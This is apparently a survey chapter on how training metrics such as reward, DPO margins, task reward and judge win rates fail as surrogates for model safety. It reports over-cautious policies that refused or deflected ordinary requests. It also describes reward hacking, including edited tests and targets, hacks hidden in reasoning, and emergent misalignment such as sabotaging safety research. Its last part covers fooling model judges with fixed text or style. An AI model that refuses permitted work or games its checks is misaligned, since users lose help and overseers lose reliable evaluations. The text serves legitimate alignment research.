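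In documented failures of reinforcement learning, the policy is often too cautious. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early policies that recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Workers had labeled the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. It gave very high scores to replies as simple as "I can't answer that." When the researchers plotted scores separately for harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, the harmlessness score was near the top of the range in the original comparisons, while the helpfulness score was still ordinary. A single average over all prompts would have hidden this difference. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the excessive caution.

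In *Constitutional AI* (2022), human ratings of harmlessness also fell late in training, both for a policy trained only to be helpful and for one trained to be helpful and harmless. The researchers think the first had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks. They suspect the second had become more evasive, which lowered its ratings because raters had been told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones. On a benchmark that counts only refusals, the second policy might have appeared to be getting safer.

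A KL penalty can make excessive refusals worse. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful and harmless prompts together. On harmful prompts, one reward scored the safety of the final answer and another scored the harmfulness of the reasoning before it. The safety reward leveled off early at a high value, but the reasoning reward continued to drive training. Both kinds of prompt shared one KL budget, so this left less of it for harmless prompts, and the model refused more of them. A developer who watched only the safety reward would have missed the increase in refusals.

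## Reward margins in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward-model score, so developers track the reward margin, which measures how much training has raised the likelihood of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The margin can widen even as the preferred response becomes less likely. In one set of experiments, safety training that widened the margin as intended made two models much more willing to help with harmful requests.

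### From reward to margin

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized goal as reinforcement learning. The starting point, called the reference model, is usually the model as it was before preference training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

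r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Apart from the constant, a response's reward is β times the gain in its log-probability since training began. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, this leaves

m = β × (gain in log π(y⁺ | x) − gain in log π(y⁻ | x))

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m).

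Here m is the reward margin. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, lists the metrics the tool logs. They include the average margin, the share of pairs with a positive margin (called margin accuracy here), and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

### How the margin can grow while both probabilities fall

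The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, and both gains can be negative. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a log from GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, trained on 100 pairs:

| Passes through the data | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
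| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first training pass and the hundredth, the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 42.3. With β at 0.1, a common setting, that adds 4.2 to the margin, enough to cut the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.01. Meanwhile, the typical preferred response became about 300 trillion times less likely. Few developers would train for 100 passes, and any exact text of this length already had almost no probability, but preferred responses often become less likely in ordinary DPO runs too.

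When the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses become more likely, because probabilities must sum to 1. For example, suppose a model gives one of two refusals to a harmful request 80 percent of the time and otherwise complies. A developer then trains it to prefer one refusal over the other. If both refusals become less likely, the model will comply more often.

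| Response | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Compliance | 20% | 78% | 17.5% |

In both results, the preferred refusal is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin and the loss are the same. But the model refuses 22 percent of the time in result A and 82.5 percent in result B. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss does not constrain how training redistributes probability over responses outside the pair.

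### Training "No" over "Never"

Several research teams had noticed that preferred responses often become less likely during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" and showed that the probability can shift to responses with the opposite meaning.

In the simplest experiments, each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer was a single token. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of answers. They repeated this with up to ten prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training cannot explain the results.

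When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never," the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average. In the first five steps, the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight stable runs. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which means the same as the preferred answer.

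Results for the other models were less consistent. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes," answers such as "No" and "Never" each gained probability early in one of five runs, and "Sure" later recovered. Gemma-2B rarely moved toward "Yes" after supervised fine-tuning, but without that step the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in seven of ten runs. These experiments show that displacement can occur without long responses or conflicting training examples, but they are weaker evidence about how long a reversal lasts.

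### Safety training that reduced refusals

The more important experiment used ordinary sentences and a realistic goal. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, 85 percent for training and the rest for testing. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

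After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The loss went down as intended, and the training data contained no reward for helpfulness that could have competed with refusing.

The models already refused so often that more than 70 percent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. On those pairs, DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favor the other, much as in result A above. For example, when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave two refusals before training but wrote the email afterward.

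### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each possible next token has its own list, called its unembedding, and the more closely this matches the hidden embedding, the more likely the token is. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" unembedding minus the "Never" unembedding, so whatever the two unembeddings have in common cancels out.

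Suppose, for simplicity, that the unembeddings differ only in how strongly they express agreement, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, a step toward agreement. For each unit the hidden embedding moves in that direction, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, while "No" falls by 1 and "Never" by 2. This widens the margin of "No" over "Never," as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

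Real unembeddings have far more dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in them. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the "No" unembedding and a component of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Most of the push therefore went in directions unrelated to "No."

For longer responses, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings as it reads the preferred response token by token, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

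CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point the same way. The second is the squared length of H⁺. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts that training on such a pair will make the preferred response less likely.

To test this, the researchers sorted pairs from two general preference datasets by score and trained three models on separate groups of 512 pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, in every model. In the groups with the lowest scores, preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, so these tests are better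 evidence for the score than the theory alone.

### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised term

Long responses can distort the CHES score, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a version that corrects for length. They repeated the training on only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs per model. They compared this with two alternatives. One added a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards raising the probability of the preferred response. The other replaced the models' own responses with human-labeled ones from SORRY-Bench, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal.

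| Training | Refusal rate | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| All pairs with supervised term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Human-labeled pairs | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| Filtered pairs | Rose more than with the supervised term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering therefore worked better than the supervised term, even though the researchers had tuned the strength of that term to produce as many refusals as possible. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit just by discarding those.

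The table also shows that a drop in the preferred log-probability can be a false alarm. It fell substantially on the filtered pairs, yet the models refused more often. The lost probability may have gone to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

Displacement is one way a better margin can accompany a worse model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked at general quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against ones from the dataset.

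As models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, following the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. With a weak KL penalty, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

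Neither the loss nor margin accuracy predicted the win rate well. For DPO and SLiC, margin accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose the data contain one comparison favoring response A over B and another favoring B over A. The loss is lowest whenever the model treats A and B alike. The model can reach that minimum by splitting its probability between them or by giving nearly all of it to a response C that does not appear in the data.

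They also argue that a fall in the preferred probability is not always a failure. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these are typical of what it writes. A model that moves away from the reference must, on average, make such responses less likely. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as the preferred log-probability fell and got worse only after it had fallen further.

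### How rarely models learn the rankings

A positive margin means that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, but the model may still give the rejected response the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) therefore measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Well-known preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored below 60 percent on most of the common datasets.

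DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly. If the reference model's log-probability is c higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50.

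Ranking accuracy is not a good substitute for the margin either. It rose with the win rate early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling. Ranking accuracy would also miss many cases of displacement, since the preferred response often remains more likely than the rejected one even as both become rare.

### Remedies since 2025

Several newer methods change the loss to protect the preferred response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's gain by a number f between 0 and 1:

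m = β × (gain in log π(y⁺ | x) − f × gain in log π(y⁻ | x)).

This weakens the push against the rejected response, which helps when the two responses are nearly the same. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses are the single word "Female."

The change also makes the margin smaller. Yang and colleagues proved that, after one training step, its effects on the preferred log-probability and on a smoothed version of margin accuracy are both proportional to 1 − f. They estimated that, for Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, the change raised the preferred log-probability for 71.4 percent of pairs and lowered the smoothed accuracy for 81.7 percent. They recommend setting f close to 1 to gain some probability without losing much margin. Models trained this way did better than DPO models on MT-Bench and in a test of win rates, neither of which tests safety. On these measures, a developer who chose the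 method with the wider margin would have chosen the worse model.

The trade-off may be avoidable. *ACPO* (2026) constrains preferred and rejected responses differently in models that process images and text. It reports a steadier reward for preferred responses and a slightly wider margin than DPO.

Researchers also disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes a method that keeps them. On Llama-3-8B, this method outperformed two others that add a loss term to prevent displacement. The tests used a general preference dataset, where displacement is often harmless, so the results do not contradict the case for filtering pairs of refusals.

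### Current practice and larger models

Displacement is still a problem. Hugging Face tells current users that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making preferred ones more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a "critical issue," and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says it is only partly understood in theory.

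It is less clear how often displacement damages safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general human preferences lowered refusals of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points in one version of a model and by 6.8 in another whose pretraining had ended with safety data. People's preference for helpful answers could explain these drops without any displacement.

Studies of larger models have not found a reversal like the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they are few and indirect. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 90 passes of DPO to refuse attacks that misuse its tools. The loss leveled off quickly, and further training did not significantly improve refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), refusals by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model rose during DPO, but the questions were culturally sensitive rather than harmful. Razin and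 colleagues do not claim that damaging displacement is universal, and developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

### The margin as a surrogate

The safety experiment is a measured case of the surrogate paradox, since the margin improved while refusals fell by 41 percentage points in one model. Training on the filtered pairs also optimized the margin, but it raised refusals. The direction of the relationship between the margin and refusals therefore depended on the data, and a developer who uses the margin to choose data needs that direction to be stable.

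The margin also cannot satisfy Prentice's fourth criterion, because it contains no information about responses outside the pair. VanderWeele's lack of transitivity probably contributed too. The loss mostly trained the model to widen the margin on pairs of two refusals, where a wider margin does not train it to refuse more often.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when comparing sources of training data. The study trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on safety pairs built from the same 10,000 prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, but jailbreaks still often succeeded. When the model being trained wrote both and a reward model chose between them, the loss stayed higher and jailbreaks succeeded least often. Choosing the dataset with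 the lowest loss would therefore have produced one of the least safe models. General benchmarks would not have revealed the difference, because scores were about equal across the datasets.

Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognize GPT-4o's style rather than what makes an answer safe. This complicates the advice to use distinct pairs. The two responses should differ in whether they refuse, but if they also differ in style, the model has an easier way to widen the margin. The evidence for using distinct pairs comes from two models and a few hundred prompts, though the improvement was large.

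Wang and colleagues' results on all six of their models support using on-policy data, meaning responses that the model itself wrote. However, they measured safety with only 100 jailbreak prompts, and the pairs that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe were also on-policy. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, which would have produced fewer pairs of near-identical refusals. It is therefore necessary to check what the pairs contain even when the data is on-policy.

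Logging the preferred log-probability adds almost no overhead and would have given a warning for both models that became less safe. It would also have given a false alarm for the filtered pairs, so a fall is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure the damage. The most direct check is to sample new answers to harmful prompts during training and count the refusals. About 22 answers from each checkpoint, each to a different prompt, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the 5 percent significance level.

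## Task reward and reward hacking

When a program can check a model's work, the task reward is the score the program gives, such as 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A model can also earn a high score by exploiting a weakness in the check, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking wastes training, and in some experiments it made models behave harmfully in situations unrelated to the task.

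### Why the reward curve looks the same

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores them. The algorithm then calculates for each attempt

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt out of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's advantage is −0.38. These numbers are the same whether the passing attempt solved the problem or tampered with the test. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

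*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple environment in which researchers can tell whether a model solved the task or hacked the reward. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. But the model can also edit the files that contain the problem and the test. It could change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. All three responses earn a reward of 1.

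The following numbers are invented. In run A the model learns arithmetic, and in run B it learns to tamper with the test.

| Training step | Run A: solved | Run A: hacked | Run B: solved | Run B: hacked | Average reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 45% | 0% | 20% | 25% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 70% | 0% | 10% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 300 | 90% | 0% | 2% | 88% | 0.90 |

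Of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent were hacks. Several of these models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked 96 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly hacked. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but this filter cannot remove hacks that pass the test too.

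### Measuring the hacking rate

Developers who suspect hacking can score the same answers with a second, stricter program that they do not use for training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models' instructions described several ways to cheat the tests. During training, the pass rate on the exploitable tests rose while the pass rate on the strict ones stayed near zero.

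A strict program may reject correct answers for other reasons, so a gap between the two pass rates does not prove hacking. Hu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a hack only if it also contained one of three known exploits. That rule misses unlisted exploits, and some of their models did learn to write the expected test answers directly into their code.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the hacking either. In a second experiment, models learned about the exploits from documents instead of instructions. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30 percent of the hacks by two Qwen models and nearly all of those by a Llama and a Gemma model.

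### From hacking to broader misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can lead to much wider misbehavior. They told a model about ways to cheat coding tests, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents added to its training data. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in these ways, and tracked its scores on six tests of misalignment.

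Misalignment rose when the model learned to reward hack. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the resulting behavior included reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. None of this earned reward during training. The effect resembles the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that here the model found the bad behavior through its own attempts.

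The Anthropic researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterward it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic ones, in which a model acts through tools such as email or a code editor. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat behavior. The models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. In a related experiment, they mixed the insecure code with good chat data. Even when the mix was 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent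 of the time, but the rate was 25 percent when it was told to format its answers as Python strings.

Reward hacking can spread into other misbehavior without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking on harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned in other ways. In one such task, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that the grader will count phrases like "grateful."

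### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, or even ask for it, and leave the instruction out afterward. If the model cheats because it was told to, training should be less likely to teach it to cheat in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that passed one visible test and failed on other inputs. Adding a request for this kind of solution to the training prompts made the model hack less and solve more problems when later prompts didn't include the request. The exact wording can matter. In an experiment on sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective.

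The reinforcement learning experiments are more important for judging reward as a surrogate, because inoculated models keep earning reward by hacking. In the Anthropic study, inoculation still sharply reduced misalignment in these models. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so a model could pass only by cheating. They ran the training four or five times per condition and combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. This score rose as models began to hack, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Some runs included an inoculation prompt. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior.

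| Training | Hacking by the end | Misalignment score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | About 100% | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Exploitable tests with inoculation prompt | High | Similar to models that never hacked |
| Approving documents, then exploitable tests | About 100% | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Only hacking could earn the reward in these runs, so the task reward and the hacking rate during training were nearly equal. Both ended up high in all three conditions, but misalignment differed greatly across them. Both metrics therefore fail Prentice's definition of a surrogate, and neither can fully mediate the effect of training on misalignment.

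Unlike inoculation, the documents made misalignment worse. They had already raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement learning, mostly on one test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out (p = 0.016). The result is surprising because the documents had apparently convinced the model that hacking was acceptable. The model described hacking favorably even when challenged, and rated its own hacks as more acceptable than the original model did. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behavior instead of replacing it.

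The hacking rate measured without the inoculation prompt might be a better surrogate. The rates in the table come from training, where the inoculated model was told that hacking was fine. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculated models hack less under ordinary instructions, so this measure might show a difference that the training curve doesn't. The studies above do not establish whether it would account for the remaining effect on misalignment.

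### Failures to replicate

The UK AI Security Institute had less success reproducing Anthropic's results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. When the instructions described the exploits but told the models not to hack, all four still learned to hack in most runs. When the models knew of the exploits only from synthetic documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

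Reward hacking was not consistently accompanied by misalignment. In the experiments with documents, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than a version trained with the exploits disabled. The evidence for the smaller Olmo model was less clear, partly because its comparison version also became more misaligned. In a setup that combined documents with instructions, hacking was associated with significantly less misalignment in the largest GPT-OSS model.

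Results also differed between tests. One run of the smaller Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of open-ended chat questions, but acted harmfully in 65 percent of trials of an agentic test in which it could frame a human colleague. The run averaged 12.8 percent across all six tests, and the agentic test accounted for more than four fifths of that.

Inoculation had no clear benefit in the smaller Olmo model, and the highest misalignment rates on two agentic tests came from inoculated runs. This is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers trained only one model per prompt. They also used a KL penalty, which they later found tends to go with less misalignment, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent. Their judge was also stricter than Anthropic's about what counts as misaligned, so the rates in the two studies are not comparable.

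These results do not support using the reward or the hacking rate as a surrogate for safety outcomes. If the same rise in hacking makes one model much more misaligned and leaves another nearly unchanged, the hacking rate is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. It can still be a useful warning within one training setup, as it was in Jose and Stastny's uninoculated runs.

Standard tests may also overstate how well inoculation works. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, inoculated models behaved well on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes when the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the models had written their own training examples or the examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally has both features, but the researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning.

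### Tracking hacking in production

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports hacking rates from the model's training. Another Claude model screened samples of training episodes from every step for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task, and judged whether those attempts had earned reward. In a large group of coding environments, rewarded attempts occurred in about 0.06 percent of episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. The rate stayed roughly stable during training. In the environments shared with recent models, attempts of any kind, rewarded or not, occurred in 20 percent or more of episodes.

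Some later measurements are consistent with the low rate. In internal use, the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, probably less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It also did better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behavior, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. But when answers had leaked into its coding environment, it was about as likely as most earlier models to use them without telling the user.

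The coding figure did not predict hacking in computer use, in which the model operates a graphical desktop. Some of these training tasks showed a login screen but supplied no password, so they rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic noticed this by reading transcripts during training, then built new tests with unfamiliar tasks. Mythos 5.1 hacked in about 15 percent of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.06 percent, which counts only successful cheating during training, but it shows that a hacking rate depends heavily on where developers measure it.

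*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found a similar dependence in a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. Training on exploitable coding tasks raised the model's hacking rate from 3 to 38 percent on one set of impossible coding problems, but only slightly on another set and on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. Teaching the model beforehand never to game an evaluation did not stop it from learning to hack code, although it still hacked less on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of this model's coding hacks.

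Developers also track how often a model's reasoning mentions being graded, a behavior OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming." For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found such reasoning in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little after that. Anthropic does not think most of these cases involve cheating, so the rate alone is weak evidence of hacking.

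Comparing system cards cannot establish a trial-level association, because each model was trained on a different mix of environments. Developers can also check the environments directly. When Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks, about half either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it. Earlier checks had missed these problems partly because they relied on older models that could not find the exploits. Anthropic has removed the affected tasks from future training runs until it can fix them, and now gives the models that check new environments much more compute to search for weaknesses.

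## Win rates given by a model judge

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether advice about a difficult conversation is good. For open-ended answers such as this advice, developers often rely on judge win rates, which agree fairly well with people's preferences. Win rates are much weaker evidence of safety, because judges respond strongly to style, which preference training also changes.

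### How a judge benchmark works

Arena-Hard-Auto, called Arena-Hard here, is a popular judge benchmark with 500 questions. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe how it produces a score:

1. The tested model answers every question. A baseline model, originally an early version of GPT-4, answers the same questions.
2. The judge, a later version of GPT-4, writes its own answer to the question and then compares the other two answers with it.
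3. The judge gives one of five verdicts, ranging from one answer being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model.
5. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, and resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

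The judge's instructions are to correct mistakes, consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and then look at creativity and missing information. They do not mention safety, so an answer that helps someone do harm could win by being thorough.

Feuer and colleagues changed parts of this procedure and found that the choice of baseline and the wording of the instructions affected the rankings most. Replacing the questions with ones from general-interest forums such as AskHistorians had little effect, which suggests that the judge mostly responds to something models do on every subject.

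In 2024, Zheng and colleagues built "null models" that return the same fixed text whatever the question. They chose text that confused the judge, and the models achieved high win rates on several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard. Cruder tricks can backfire. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative, the model's score fell by about half.

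### Style and substance

To find out what drives the verdicts, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge rated each answer on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. The instructions did not say how to weight the criteria. The table gives each criterion's correlation with the overall score across models, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
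|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

One fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues attribute its rank to its long, instructive and blandly polite answers, and call the behavior "stylistic reward hacking."

The correlation of 0.999 does not prove that judges consider only style. A judge writes all its ratings in one reply, so a good overall impression could raise the style rating, rather than good style raising the overall rating. When Feuer and colleagues analyzed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the ratings for style, completeness and correctness largely rose and fell together. Safety ratings were almost unrelated to the others. They were also nearly identical for most models, so they could hardly have affected the ranking.

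A second experiment gives better evidence because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers directly. They altered every answer from their top-scoring model in one of four ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors by editing the answers by hand. In one case, they changed advice to store data in a consistent format into advice to store it inconsistently. If the win rate started at 40 percent, a 13 percent relative loss would leave about 35 percent, and a 96 percent relative loss would leave less than 2 percent.

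The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because the factual error changed one statement, while the sarcastic version changed the whole answer and was deliberately rude, so many people would also have rejected it. The researchers did not test answers altered to be dangerous. Even so, one wrong fact may do more harm than an unpleasant tone to a user who follows the advice, and the judge's penalties were far from reflecting that.

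### Association across models and across interventions

Feuer and colleagues then compared win rates with scores on SOS-Bench, which combines 19 benchmarks that have known answers. It contains 152,380 questions about world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The safety questions cover topics such as jailbreaks, toxic text, social bias and hazardous knowledge.

Their main finding is that judges' preferences do not correlate with these measures, but some of their figures are less clear-cut. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two general collections of questions with known answers, compared with 0.81 with user votes on Chatbot Arena. With only eight models, the 95 percent interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.30 to 0.89.

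Even a precise correlation across models would not show whether a training change that raises the win rate also improves safety. That requires trial-level association, and a few of the results from Feuer and colleagues are relevant to it. They measured three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO on the same preference data.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate before | Win rate after | Safety before | Safety after |
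|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 | 40.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 | 12.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 13.8 | 47.9 | 48.5 |

Across the six models in the table, win rate and safety have a correlation of about −0.18. Yet in all three cases DPO raised both, win rates by 22.8, 8.1 and 4.6 points and safety scores by 5.0, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is negative mainly because the Tulu models were relatively safe but had low win rates, while the Magpie model started with a higher win rate and the worst safety score. Comparing each model with its own starting point removes these differences.

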